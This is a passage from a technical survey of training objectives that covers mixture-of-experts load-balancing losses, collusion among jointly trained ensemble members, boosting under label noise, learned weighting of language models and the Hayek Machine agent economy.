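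Wang and Kantarcioglu (2025), in *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques*, generalize this last case by pointing out that every division of the tokens gives the same loss whenever the average probabilities are equal. *MoETTA* (2025) offers a proof that the loss cannot fall below 1 when each token goes to one expert, but the proof wrongly treats Σᵢ fᵢPᵢ as the average probability of the chosen expert. In the example above, the first is 0.462 and the second is 0.702.

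Wang and Kantarcioglu conclude that the loss fails to push toward balance when the average probabilities are equal. That is true of the loss's value, but its gradient still pushes toward balance because training holds fᵢ fixed. In the example, each unit of probability adds 1.2 to the loss for expert 1 and 0.8 for expert 2, so training shifts tokens toward expert 2. The push is about 25 times stronger on the undecided tokens than on the certain ones, and an undecided token switches once its probability for expert 1 falls by slightly more than 0.01. The balancing loss would therefore soon end the imbalance unless the task loss opposed it. The more immediate danger is that a designer who monitors only L would take 0.924 as a sign of excellent balance.

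We found no published measurement of whether trained routers settle into such states. In a model that Ahrac and colleagues trained with the loss, the busiest expert in a layer still received on average 53% more tokens than an equal share. But we can't tell from that figure whether the loss was misleadingly low at the time.

*φ-Balancing for Mixture-of-Experts Training* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method that penalizes each expert according to a running average of its probability and ignores token counts. In the example, this would penalize expert 2 more than expert 1 and push still more tokens to expert 1. The paper nevertheless reports more even loads than with the standard loss, so the problem may be rare. This evidence is weak because the paper's algorithm uses "loads" to mean average probabilities, and the reported loads may not be token counts.

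A designer could test for the loophole by recording fᵢ and Pᵢ in every layer and looking for uneven token counts where L is at or below 1. If a trained router stayed in that state, its busy experts would still receive extra tokens because of how the penalty is computed. That would be rule exploitation if the extra tokens did not improve the model's predictions.

### Balancing within small batches

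The best-measured conflict between load balancing and the task comes from how many texts the load-balancing loss covers at once. Large training runs split each batch among many devices, and common training software calculates this loss separately for each device's portion, called a micro-batch. A micro-batch may contain only a few sequences, often from a single source.

Suppose one device has a sequence of computer code and another has an equally long piece of a novel. The router sends all the code to expert 1 and all the novel to expert 2, both with near certainty. On each device, one expert processes all the input, so the loss calculated there is 2, the maximum. If the loss is calculated over both devices together, it is 1, which means the same specialisation gets no penalty.

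Qiu and colleagues extended the load-balancing loss to more sequences by sharing token counts between devices. The table compares models that differ in how many sequences the loss covered. Lower perplexity is better.

| Total parameters | Sequences balanced together | Perplexity | Score on school mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 billion | 4 | 7.347 | 21.3% |
| 3.4 billion | 512 | 7.198 | 25.4% |
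| 15 billion | 16 | 5.778 | 48.1% |
| 15 billion | 512 | 5.603 | 54.3% |
| 43 billion | 8 | 5.862 | 42.1% |
| 43 billion | 128 | 5.779 | 46.3% |

The mathematics scores are noisy, since the smallest model reached 28.8% with 128 sequences and 25.4% with 512. Perplexity is more consistent and kept falling as the scope grew from 2 to 512 sequences, although the gains slowed after 128. In the smallest model, widening the scope from 2 sequences to 8 helped more than using six experts per token instead of four.

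A wider scope also means more tokens, which makes the counts less noisy. To separate this effect from that of more varied text, the researchers counted tokens in a random sample the size of a micro-batch but drawn from the whole batch. Perplexity was 8.041, almost the same as the 8.038 for the full batch and well below the 8.167 for ordinary micro-batches, so the improvement came from the variety of text rather than the number of tokens.

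With four sequences per micro-batch, cutting the penalty weight from 0.008 to 0.004 lowered perplexity from 8.167 to 8.154, only about a tenth of the gain from the wider scope. A further cut to 0.001 raised it slightly to 8.159. A designer who varied only the weight would have concluded that balancing barely hurt task performance.

The damage is hard to undo later. In another set of runs, perplexity was 7.383 when the loss covered 2 sequences throughout training and 7.199 when it covered 512. Switching from 2 to 512 after a tenth of training recovered just over half the difference, and switching halfway through recovered a third. This fits the evidence that many routing choices become fixed early.

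The wider scope slows training because tokens can be even across the whole batch but uneven on each device. The 43-billion-parameter model took 1.64 seconds per step instead of 1.55. The two purposes of balancing can have separate penalties, and Qiu and colleagues added a micro-batch penalty with 1% of the main penalty's weight. This cut the time to 1.59 seconds, recovering more than half of the lost speed, but raised perplexity from 5.779 to 5.795, losing about a fifth of the improvement.

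### Measuring specialisation directly

Perplexity does not show whether experts have specialised. In *MoE Routing Testbed*, Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026) built a test in which the right division of labour is roughly known. They trained small models on Wikipedia articles in eight languages with different scripts, such as Thai, Hebrew and Korean. Each model had 32 experts and used four per token, so four experts could specialise in each language.

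They measured two quantities:

- *Routing purity* is the share of an expert's tokens that come from its most common language, averaged over the experts. They calculated it only for tokens that clearly belong to one language, because digits and punctuation appear in all of them.
- *Expert utilisation* is Σᵢ min(fᵢ, 1/N), which is 1 when the load is even. In the two-expert example with the misleading loss of 0.924, it is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, so it detects the imbalance.

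The paper also tests a reference router that sends language-specific tokens to fixed groups of experts and learns where to send the rest. It predicted text better than every learned router tested. A version that sorted all tokens by language did worst, so complete specialisation was not ideal either.

Across 98 configurations, Falke and colleagues found that the number of sequences the balancing loss covered mattered more than which of four balancing methods they used. When the loss covered one sequence, weakening it raised purity and lowered utilisation in a nearly linear trade-off. When it covered more, routers could score well on both, and models whose routers did so also tended to predict text better. The researchers then trained models with 9.6 billion parameters on two trillion tokens. Utilisation was about 0.96 whether the loss covered 4, 16 or 64 sequences, but covering more sequences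 improved predictions, especially on scientific and mathematical text.

Some systems cap the number of tokens each expert can process on a device and skip the rest, which can cancel this benefit. Under strict caps, models with strong balancing over small batches performed best in the testbed, because the harm from skipped tokens outweighed the benefit of specialisation.

Balancing may also be harder in practice than in the testbed, where all eight languages have the same amount of text and a perfectly specialised router is therefore perfectly balanced over a full batch. In the earlier example of English and Finnish text, balancing over a wider scope would not remove the conflict, because the Finnish expert would still get only a tenth of the tokens. Ten equally sized experts could resolve it, with one for Finnish and nine for English. So whether balancing over a full batch conflicts with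 specialisation depends on how well the mix of text can be divided among the experts.

### What the loss does to the router

Balancing also changes what the router learns. The task loss usually updates a router row only when the router selects that row's expert, but the balancing loss depends on every expert's probability, so it updates every row on every token. Each update is a multiple of the token's hidden state, so all the rows can pick up whatever the hidden states have in common.

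Ahrac and colleagues trained two one-billion-parameter models from the same starting weights, one with the balancing loss and the other with a bias on each expert's score (described below). They measured the average cosine similarity between router rows, which is 1 for rows that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones.

| Layer | With the balancing loss | With biases only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
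| 4 | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.57 | 0.13 |

On average, the rows were nearly three times more similar with the loss. Ahrac and colleagues argue that this leaves the router with less information for telling experts apart, but that does not follow from similarity alone. Suppose two experts have the rows (10, 1) and (10, −1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.98. For a token (x₁, x₂), their scores differ by 2x₂. The rows (0, 1) and (0, −1) point in opposite directions but give the same difference. The shared 10 adds 10x₁ to both scores, so it changes neither the chosen expert nor the softmax weights.

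The measured difference in perplexity was also small, at 15.09 for the model with the loss and 15.01 for the model without it. Balancing may not explain all of that difference, because the model with the loss also had a penalty on large router scores. The similarity between router rows also does not appear in every model. *Coupling Experts and Routers in Mixture-of-Experts via an Auxiliary Loss* (Lv, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports an average absolute cosine similarity of only 0.15 between router rows in a three-billion-parameter model that used the balancing loss.

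A proof by Wang and colleagues helps to explain what a shared component does. They split each hidden state x into the average c and the remainder x − c, and use a simplified loss, the squared distance between the experts' average probabilities and 1/N. When the scores zᵢ are small, expert i's probability is approximately 1/N + (zᵢ − z̄)/N, where z̄ is the average score over the experts. The remainders cancel when we average over tokens, which leaves

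average probability of expert i ≈ 1/N + (rᵢ · c − average of rⱼ · c)/N

where rᵢ is the expert's router row. The loss is close to zero only if rᵢ · c is nearly the same for every expert. In other words, balancing stops the shared direction from influencing which expert wins. Rows that all have the same component along c would achieve this, and they would also look alike, so the proof may account for part of what Ahrac and colleagues measured.

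Removing the shared direction probably helps over a large and varied batch, because that direction does not distinguish tokens from each other, and in Hernanz's experiments it overloaded a few experts in the first layer. In a micro-batch of code, however, the shared direction may mark the text as code, in which case balancing removes information that a specialised router needs. Wang and colleagues suggest this as a possible explanation for the results on small batches.

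The evidence from finished models is less certain. The router of gpt-oss-20b, which its developers trained with a balancing loss, suppresses the shared direction in deeper layers, while the router of Trinity-Mini-Base, trained without one, does not. But the two models were also trained with different optimisers, and Trinity-Mini-Base's hidden states did not become more alike with depth, so its router had less to suppress.

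### Does some balancing help the task?

One defense of the balancing loss is that idle experts waste capacity, so balancing may improve a model's predictions even if its designer doesn't care about speed. The most dramatic support comes from *MoETTA*, an image classifier that keeps adjusting itself while in use. Its average accuracy on distorted and unusual images was 66.2% with the balancing loss and 21.3% without it. With no adjustment it reached about 55%, so adjusting without balancing made it less accurate.

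*MoETTA* is an extreme case because its classifier adjusts itself without correct answers, by making its own predictions more confident. A few bad experts can then reinforce their own mistakes. A language model learns from the actual next token, which should limit this problem. Even in *MoETTA*, a small weight on the load-balancing loss worked best.

For language models, the small-batch results of Qiu and colleagues support the reply only slightly. Perplexity rose by 0.005 when they cut the balancing weight from 0.004 to 0.001, and none of their runs removed balancing completely. The testbed results support the reply more strongly, because the models that predicted best combined high purity with high utilisation.

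The reply therefore justifies preventing severe neglect of experts over the whole range of training text, but not forcing every short passage to use every expert equally. That stricter rule mainly improves hardware efficiency, and where both have been measured, it reduced accuracy far more than balancing over a wide batch did.

### Balancing without a loss

One alternative adds a bias to each expert's score when the router chooses experts. After each batch, an expert's bias goes up by a small fixed amount if it received too few tokens and down by the same amount if it received too many. The router still uses the original scores to weight the experts' outputs, so balancing adds no gradient to the router.

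Suppose many tokens give expert 1 a score of 0.50 and expert 2 a score of 0.45. If expert 1's bias falls by 0.001 per batch and expert 2's rises by the same amount, the gap closes after 25 batches and the tokens begin to switch to expert 2. *A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) analyses a version in which the bias changes in proportion to the difference between an expert's load and its target, much as a price responds to excess demand.

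Removing the gradient does not remove the conflict with the task. The tokens in the example go to expert 2 even though the router scored expert 1 higher. The comparisons with the balancing loss also disagree:

| Comparison | Balancing loss | Biases only |
|---|---|---|
| Ahrac and colleagues, perplexity | 15.09 | 15.01 |
| Qiu and colleagues, perplexity, 4 sequences | 8.167 | 8.521 |
| Qiu and colleagues, perplexity, 512 sequences | 8.038 | 8.080 |

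Scope also matters for biases, and in these runs it mattered more for them than for the loss. Qiu and colleagues' models also differed in how they turned scores into probabilities, which may explain the small gap at 512 sequences. In the testbed, the two methods performed about equally at the same scope, but the bias method was harder to adjust. It gave the same amount of balancing over a range of update sizes and stopped working outside that range.

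*Expert-choice routing* reverses the selection by having each expert pick a fixed number of tokens. With 100 tokens, four experts and an average of one expert per token, each expert takes the 25 tokens that score highest for it. This guarantees an even load, but several experts may pick the same token, and some tokens may not be picked at all. The main problem, as Qiu and colleagues note, is that the choice depends on scores from the whole sequence. When a model is generating text, the later tokens don't exist yet. Researchers worked around this with extra routers and training phases, but demonstrated it only with two experts.

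### Improving the experts instead

Two newer methods keep the balancing loss and try to improve what the experts learn. The *expert-router coupling loss* of Lv and colleagues aims to make each expert best at the tokens its router row attracts. At each training step:

1. It treats every router row as a stand-in for the tokens that the row attracts, and adds some random noise.
2. It feeds each stand-in to the input weights of all the experts and measures how strongly each expert responds.
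3. It adds a penalty if expert j responds to expert i's stand-in more than α times as strongly as expert i does, or if expert i responds that strongly to the stand-in of another expert.

In a model with 15 billion parameters, this raised the average over eight benchmarks from 45.8% to 47.0%. It slowed training by 0.2% to 0.8% and barely changed the load. A smaller α pushes experts to specialise more, sometimes too much. The best α was 1 in a model with 64 experts and 0.5 in one with 256.

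Lv and colleagues point out that enlarging one expert's weights or router row reduces some terms of this penalty but increases others, so an expert may not be able to exploit the penalty that way. The trained weights were slightly smaller than in the ordinary model, while the penalty fell to almost zero. Removing the random noise caused a subtler failure, in which the experts matched the exact router rows but not the real tokens routed to them, and much of the benefit disappeared.

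*Distributionally robust training* is meant to strengthen weak experts so that sending a token to the wrong one does less harm. Teng, Li and Wen (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training*, divide the loss on each token among its experts according to router weight and output size. Experts with a larger running total of loss then count for more in training. A model with 10.3 billion parameters trained this way averaged 67.7% on seven benchmarks, compared with 66.3% for the standard loss and 64.3% for biases only. Deliberately sending tokens to lower-ranked experts caused 4.3% less extra loss than in the standard model.

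It is less clear that helping weak experts produced the gain. The method uses an expert's total loss, so an expert with 100 tokens and a loss of 2 on each can get more weight than one with 20 tokens and a loss of 4 on each. The size of the adjustment made little difference. In a smaller model, the benchmark average was 54.9% at both the strongest and the weakest setting, compared with 54.0% for standard training. At the weakest setting, an expert whose attributed loss was higher by 10 would have received only about 0.1% more weight. Training with equal weights for all experts would show how much of the improvement comes from favouring the weak ones.

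## Do ensemble members trained together fake their disagreement?

Members of an equally weighted ensemble can't take influence from one another, as experts behind a router can, but joint training still lets them affect how the others learn. Training them to minimise the error of their average prediction usually produces a worse ensemble than training each member alone, even though the average is what the designer will use. Jeffares and colleagues attribute this to learner collusion, in which members shift their predictions in opposite directions and the shifts cancel in the average.

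### How disagreement enters the error

Let fⱼ be the prediction of member j, f̄ the average of the M predictions, and y the target. Each member's error has two parts:

fⱼ − y = (fⱼ − f̄) + (f̄ − y)

We square both sides and average over the members. The cross term, 2(fⱼ − f̄)(f̄ − y), averages to zero because the members' distances from their own average add up to zero. That leaves

(1/M) Σⱼ (fⱼ − y)² = (f̄ − y)² + (1/M) Σⱼ (fⱼ − f̄)²

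The left side is the average member error. The first term on the right is the ensemble's error, and the second is the spread of the members around their average, called *diversity*. Rearranging gives

ensemble error = average member error − diversity

The table applies this to two members when the target is 10.

| Case | Predictions | Ensemble error | Average member error | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
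| Both members accurate | 10 and 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Opposite offsets | 15 and 5 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| The same members on a new input | 15 and 7 | 1 | 17 | 16 |

The first two cases have the same ensemble error, so a loss computed on the average can't distinguish two accurate members from two bad ones whose errors cancel. In the third case, the second member's offset is −3 instead of −5, so the errors no longer fully cancel and the average is 11.

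Jeffares and colleagues use a weight β to move gradually from independent to joint training. The loss becomes the average member error minus β times the diversity, so β = 0 means independent training and β = 1 means joint training. For squared error, the gradient with respect to one member's prediction is

(2/M) [(f̄ − y) + (1 − β)(fⱼ − f̄)]

The first term corrects the average. The second pulls the member back toward the average and disappears when β is 1. If the target is 10 and two members predict 15 and 5, independent training moves both predictions toward 10, but joint training leaves them where they are.

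### The cost on real networks

On ImageNet, joint training did worse with all eight types of network that Jeffares and colleagues tried, by 4.2 to 13.6 percentage points. The table shows four of the eight networks.

| Ensemble | Independent training | Joint training |
|---|---|---|
| Three ResNet-34 networks | 73.11% | 68.91% |
| Five ResNet-18 networks | 68.10% | 62.74% |
| Three DenseNets | 70.62% | 60.81% |
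| Five SqueezeNets | 56.25% | 42.69% |

To check whether collusion was the cause, they trained ensembles of 5 to 20 small networks on four regression datasets, with 11 values of β. They looked for three signs of collusion on test data:

- *Excessive diversity.* Diversity stayed fairly low for most values of β and rose sharply near 1, often to well above the ensemble's own error.
- *Constant offsets.* Some members predicted too high or too low by about the same amount on every input. Subtracting each member's average offset removed about half of the diversity at β = 1.
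- *Dependence on other members.* Removing 20% to 60% of the members at random raised the error far more near β = 1 than elsewhere.

The sharp rise near 1 has a mathematical explanation. For squared error, training with a given β is equivalent to training each member alone on a target shifted to offset the ensemble's error. Suppose the ensemble predicts 12 when the target is 10, an error of 2. Each member then trains toward 8 at β = 0.75, a shift equal to the error, and toward −8 at β = 0.99, a shift nine times as large.

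The second test gives the best evidence that some of the disagreement is fake, because a constant offset contains no information about the input. But offsets that cancel on one input cancel on every input, so subtracting them doesn't change the ensemble's prediction. This is therefore the one kind of fake disagreement that can't harm the complete ensemble. On one dataset about Facebook posts, diversity grew very large while the ensemble's test error hardly changed.

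The harm may instead come from offsets that vary with the input, which may cancel on the training data but not on new data, as in the example. Jeffares and colleagues also suggest that colluding members may be copies of one model with offsets added. Averaging such copies gives little protection against the mistakes of any one of them.

The third test is less specific to collusion. An ensemble of real specialists would also suffer if it lost some of them.

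Jeffares and colleagues then measured the *generalization gap*, which is the loss on test data minus the loss on training data, for image classifiers trained for 100 passes through the CIFAR datasets. The gap levelled off under independent training but grew much larger under joint training. The jointly trained ensembles also learned the training data more slowly, so overfitting was not their only problem.

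### Does any member gain from an offset?

An offset does not increase a member's share, because the members' weights in the ensemble are fixed and, under joint training with squared error, every member's output receives the same gradient. So although the word "collusion" suggests that the members gain something, this is not rule exploitation as defined here.

The joint loss doesn't reward offsets either. Jeffares and colleagues describe diversity as a second objective that members can inflate, but Özdogan, Bronstein and colleagues (2026) object in *Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art* that, if the average prediction stays the same, any increase in diversity raises the average member error by the same amount. In the example, both rise by 25.

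This objection is correct, but it does not rule out collusion. At β = 1, no penalty pulls the members toward the average, so large offsets can persist without being rewarded. Overfitting is the better name for the result, because training lowers exactly the loss it was set to minimise on the training data, and the damage appears on new data.

A useful control would be a single network with as many parameters as the whole ensemble, since a jointly trained ensemble is in effect one network with separate branches. If the single network overfitted just as badly, collusion would add little to the explanation.

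Özdogan and colleagues present their results as evidence that disagreement learned jointly can carry over to new data. They trained a network to identify speech sounds from brain recordings, averaging its scores over several recordings of the same sound and computing the loss on that average. With 100 recordings per prediction, accuracy was 64.1%, compared with 11.3% when the same kind of network trained on single recordings and the researchers averaged its predicted probabilities afterwards. Training on the average was the best method in six of seven settings. In the seventh, which used imagined digits, averaging afterwards did better.

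However, in these experiments one network processes every recording with the same weights, so it cannot give one recording a constant positive offset and another a matching negative one. They show that a loss on the average can work, but they do not test whether separate networks collude.

*Joint End-to-End Training of Weighted BP Decoder Ensembles* (2026) describes ten separate decoders that learned to disagree usefully. The decoders correct errors in transmitted blocks of data, and training updated whichever one had the lowest loss on each block. The ensemble's failure rate fell from 0.81% to 0.28%, although every decoder became worse on its own. Averaged over all pairs, when at least one of two decoders failed on a block, both failed 88.5% of the time before training and 31.5% afterwards. So the weakness of individual members doesn't by itself show that their disagreement is fake.

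### Members that stop learning

Joint training can also fail on the training data itself. In *Improving the Optimisation Landscape for Particle Mixtures*, Lin, Frazier and colleagues (2026) trained ensembles of eight *adapters*, small sets of extra weights attached to one frozen language model. Each ensemble answered multiple-choice questions by averaging the probabilities from its eight versions of the model.

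The loss was the negative logarithm of the members' average probability for the correct answer. With this loss, each example contributes to a member's update in proportion to that member's *responsibility*. This is the member's probability for the correct answer divided by the sum of all the members' probabilities for it. Suppose one of two members gives the correct answer a probability of 0.8 and the other gives it 0.01. Their responsibilities are 0.8/0.81 = 0.988 and 0.01/0.81 = 0.012, so the second member gets only about 1% of the training signal, even though it has more to learn from the example.

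With the language model Qwen3-4B, joint training ended with a loss of 0.261 for the averaged prediction on the training data. Independent training reached 0.004, even though it never optimised that loss directly. With Llama 3.2-3B, three of the eight jointly trained members gave the same answer to every question in one test set.

This resembles the feedback loop in routers, because members that already do well on an example get most of the training on it. This doesn't exploit the rule, since a member gets its responsibility by predicting the correct answer. Unlike in a router, a member that gets little training on an example still counts fully in the average. If one member gives the correct answer a probability of 1 and the other seven give it 0, the average is only 0.125.

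Neglect of this kind can't explain all the results of Jeffares and colleagues. Their ImageNet ensembles averaged probabilities, so neglect may have contributed to those results. But it can't occur in their regression experiments, or when an ensemble averages its members' scores before turning them into probabilities, because in both cases every member's output gets the same gradient. Joint training did badly with averaged scores too, so there seem to be at least two separate failures.

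Mixing 10% of the independent loss into the joint loss, as Lin and colleagues did (β = 0.9), addresses both problems. In the example with two members, this raises the weak member's share of the signal from 1.2% to 0.9 × 1.2% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 6.1%. In the regression example, it restores a tenth of the pull toward the average, so the predictions 15 and 5 have a loss of 2.5 instead of 0.

| Model and ensemble size | Loss on new questions, joint training | Loss on new questions, with 10% independent loss |
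|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B, 8 members | 0.610 | 0.427 |
| Llama 3.2-3B, 16 members | 0.960 | 0.390 |
| Qwen3-4B, 8 members | 0.406 | 0.319 |
| Qwen3-4B, 16 members | 0.718 | 0.334 |

Lin and colleagues trained each setting of their main comparison only once, so small differences between mixtures are weak evidence that one is better. The best mixture depends on the model. Llama 3.2-1B, the weakest of the four models they tried, needed fully independent training to reach its best accuracy, while the two strongest came close to theirs with 1% of the independent loss.

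Jeffares and colleagues tried a different fix. For each batch, they left out a random 20% to 60% of the members, so that no member's offset could depend on another member to cancel it. Diversity fell, but the ensemble did not improve. Each member trained on fewer examples and became weaker.

### Rewarding disagreement directly

*Negative correlation learning* (Yong Liu and Xin Yao, 1999) rewards each member for differing from the average, much as a load-balancing loss rewards a router for spreading its tokens. For squared error, this is equivalent to choosing a value of β, up to a scaling factor, so joint training is one setting of the method. If the designer chooses a larger reward than joint training uses, members can lower their training loss by faking disagreement.

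At β = 1.1, the predictions 15 and 5 have a loss of 25 − 1.1 × 25 = −2.5, which is better than the loss of 0 for two accurate members. The predictions 110 and −90 have a loss of −1,000. An older analysis gave an upper limit on β of M/(M − 1), which is 1.25 for five members. Below that limit, one member moving alone can't lower the loss without bound, but two members moving in opposite directions can as soon as β exceeds 1. Jeffares and colleagues proved that the limit of 1 applies to a wide range of losses.

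Faked disagreement is the closest thing to rule exploitation in a jointly trained ensemble, since a useless trait spreads only because of how the loss is computed. But the members have equal weights, so none can gain influence over the prediction.

Recent attempts to reward diversity have had mixed results. In *Virtual neural networks* (2026), an ensemble with a diversity reward never did better than random guessing, and training on the ensemble's score alone worked better. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) applies negative correlation learning to language models but trains them one after another, so that earlier members can't shift to cancel the errors of later ones. It also measures disagreement only on the top-ranked word, because members can differ in many meaningless ways across the full list of word probabilities.

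Members can also agree too much. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) studies classifiers that share one frozen network and tend to learn the same decisions. It rewards them for disagreeing on inputs outside the ordinary training data. Disagreement on those inputs is part of the outer objective because it is meant to warn that an input is unfamiliar.

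### Boosting and wrong labels

*Boosting* trains members one at a time and gives them unequal votes. AdaBoost, the best-known version, keeps a weight on every training example. Each round has three steps:

1. AdaBoost trains a new classifier on the weighted examples and adds up the weights of those it gets wrong. This total is its weighted error, ε.
2. The classifier receives a vote of α = ½ ln((1 − ε)/ε).
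3. AdaBoost multiplies the weight of each misclassified example by e^α and every other weight by e^−α, then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

Suppose there are ten examples with a weight of 0.1 each, and one has the wrong label. The first classifier disagrees with that label and makes one real mistake. Its weighted error is 0.2, so its vote is ½ ln 4 = 0.69. The two examples it supposedly got wrong now have weights of 0.25 each, and the other eight have 0.0625 each. Two classifiers are candidates for the second round:

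| Candidate | Labels it disagrees with | Weighted error | Vote | Real mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Only the wrong label | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0 of 10 |
| B | Three correct labels | 0.1875 | 0.73 | 4 of 10 |

AdaBoost chooses B because its weighted error is lower. B then outvotes the first classifier wherever they disagree, and the number of examples the ensemble misclassifies rises from one to four. Later rounds may correct this.

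Dietterich (1999), in *An Experimental Comparison of Three Methods for Constructing Ensembles of Decision Trees*, measured the effect on nine datasets by changing some labels at random. The comparison included *bagging*, which trains each tree on a random resample of the data without giving difficult examples more weight. Each cell shows the number of datasets on which AdaBoost was better, worse or not clearly different.

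| Wrong labels | AdaBoost against a single tree | AdaBoost against bagging |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 / 0 / 3 | 5 / 0 / 4 |
| 5% | 3 / 3 / 3 | 1 / 5 / 3 |
| 10% | 2 / 3 / 4 | 1 / 6 / 2 |
| 20% | 3 / 6 / 0 | 0 / 6 / 3 |

Wrong labels are a fault in the designer's measure, but all the methods had the same labels. With 20% of the labels wrong, bagging still beat a single tree on seven datasets and lost on none. AdaBoost's way of weighting examples and votes therefore made the wrong labels much more damaging.

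*A more robust boosting algorithm* (2009) explains why. As the ensemble votes more strongly against an example's label, AdaBoost's penalty for that example grows exponentially, while the penalty in LogitBoost, a related method, grows roughly linearly. When the vote against a label reaches 6, AdaBoost's penalty is about 403 and LogitBoost's is about 6, so a few wrong labels can dominate AdaBoost's training.

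A gentler penalty of this kind can still fail. *The perils of being unhinged* (2021) restates a theorem by Philip Long and Rocco Servedio about convex penalties, whose slope never decreases as the vote against a label grows. For any such penalty and any rate of random label errors below one half, there is a dataset on which minimising the penalty does no better than guessing. The theorem doesn't apply to BrownBoost, because its penalty levels off, and the experiments in *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) support the claim that it resists label errors.

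In *What killed the Convex Booster?*, Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022) argue that the failure comes from the type of model, not the penalty. Models that separate the classes with a straight line fail on the theorem's dataset. With more flexible models, such as decision trees, their boosting algorithm learns the best possible predictor on the same data while keeping a convex penalty. But their analysis assumes that training covers every possible input, so it does not address overfitting. Dietterich's ensembles used decision trees, and wrong labels still hurt their performance.

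### Learned weights for language models

Designers can also combine language models that are already trained, giving some models' votes more weight than others. *Best-of-∞* (2025) reports that an ensemble can beat its best single model when the voting weights are learned from a small number of problems with known answers. A weaker model can help a stronger one only if their mistakes differ in the right way.

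Ali (2026) counts the wrong answers that a second model corrects and the right answers it makes wrong in *Quantifying Diversity of Thought*. Suppose model A answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and model B answers 60. If B is right on 15 of the questions A gets wrong, A must be right on 25 of the questions B gets wrong. A weighted vote that corrects 9 of those 15 answers but loses 5 of those 25 gets four more questions right than A alone. The amount of disagreement doesn't determine the gain by itself, because it includes both the questions where only A is right and those where only B is.

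Ali tested ten models on science questions and computer forensics tasks. The correlation between two models' correct answers alone explained at most 9% of the variation in how much pairing them helped. A formula that also used their accuracies, fitted to one set of science questions, ranked the pairs well on the forensics tasks (rank correlation 0.84) but less well on a second set of science questions (0.51).

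In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) asked 15 language models to forecast yes-or-no events and learned a weight for each model from 160 older questions. On 94 newer questions, the weighted forecast had a mean squared error of 0.241, compared with 0.313 for a simple average. Models whose errors differed from the others' tended to get larger weights, positive or negative (rank correlation 0.48). The size of a model's weight had close to zero correlation with its accuracy. Nine of the 15 weights were negative, so a higher forecast from one of those models lowered the weighted forecast.

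A large weight on an inaccurate model is not drift if the model adds something the others lack, which is how Douven reads the weights. But the evidence is thin. With only 15 models, a correlation of 0.48 could easily be chance. Always forecasting 50% gives an error of 0.25, and the simple average did worse than that, while the learned weights did barely better.

Much of the improvement may therefore have come from making the forecasts less confident. A formula that used only two of the models did almost as well, with an error of 0.243, and it can't produce a forecast below 27% or above 73%. The weighted forecasts did contain some real information, since they were higher for true statements than for false ones 63% of the time, compared with 50% for the simple average. Comparing the weighted forecasts with a simple average pulled toward 50% would show how much of the gain came from the models'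 disagreement.

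## Can payment rules make a part's gain match the whole system's gain?

Learned weights are meant to match each model's influence to its contribution after training ends. A payment rule is meant to do this while the parts are still competing, so that a part loses by harming the whole. *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* (Baum, 1999) proposed the Hayek Machine, a market named after the economist Friedrich Hayek and intended to give every part an incentive to improve the whole system.

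Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, developed it further. The parts are small programs, called agents, and each has some money. One agent at a time owns the "world", meaning the problem to be solved, and only the owner may act on it. The system runs a series of auctions:

1. Every agent simulates its program on the current state and estimates how valuable the resulting state would be. It bids that amount, or all its money if it has less.
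2. The highest bidder wins and pays its bid to the previous owner. In the first auction, the payment goes to the world.
3. The winner carries out its actions and collects any reward.
4. It also receives the winning bid from the next auction.

Holland's bucket brigade passes payments back in a similar way, but it splits each reward among several rules, so no single rule owns it.

Wealth determines which agents reproduce. An agent with more than ten times the standard starting sum creates mutated children, pays each child's starting sum from its own money, and takes about a tenth of each child's profits. Agents pay a small tax on the computing they use. If an agent's wealth falls below its starting sum, the system removes it and gives its remaining money to its creator.

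### Following the money

The table shows the payments in one real solution to Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides cars around a grid to let one of them out. The table leaves out taxes and payments to creators.

| Auction | Winner | Pays | Receives | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent 1052 | 6.749 | 7.369 | 0.620 |
| 2 | Agent 1011 | 7.369 | 9.208 | 1.839 |
| 3 | Agent 1006 | 9.208 | 13.741 | 4.533 |
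| 4 | Agent 1198 | 13.741 | 13.853, from itself | 0.112 |
| 5 | Agent 1198 | 13.853 | 13, the reward | −0.853 |

The gains add up to 6.251, which is the reward of 13 minus the first bid of 6.749. All the other payments cancel because each goes from one agent to another. Agent 1198 bid slightly too much and lost money here, but it was making a profit on other puzzles.

Baum and Durdanovic require that everything have an owner, that trades be voluntary, and that trades between agents neither create nor destroy money. They argue that if agents also accept only profitable trades, a newcomer can earn money only by increasing the total that the world pays in. An owner can always refuse to sell by outbidding everyone else, which costs it nothing because it pays itself.

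The argument holds only if agents bid close to what a state is worth. Suppose agent B can finish a problem for a reward of 100, and a newcomer can finish it less well for 90. If B bids 100, the newcomer must pay more than 100 to win and so loses more than 10. But if B bids only 60, the newcomer can win with 61 and gain 29. The seller gets 1 more than before, B misses a profit of 40, and the reward from the world is 10 lower. The buyer and seller both gain, so the system can lose even when every agent refuses unprofitable trades. Competition can correct B's low bid, since a copy of B that bid 62 would win and gain 38.

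Bids can also be too high. If a buyer pays 120 for a state that will bring in only 100 from the world, the seller's extra 20 comes out of the buyer's own money. A buyer who keeps doing this eventually runs out, so sellers can't profit from such mistakes for long unless new money keeps entering the system.

### Blocks World

The main test was a stacking problem called Blocks World. One stack of n coloured blocks serves as a template, and another n blocks with the same colours are spread over three other stacks. The agents must copy the template onto one of those three stacks by moving one block at a time, then declare that they have finished. They get a reward of n for a correct copy and nothing for partial progress.

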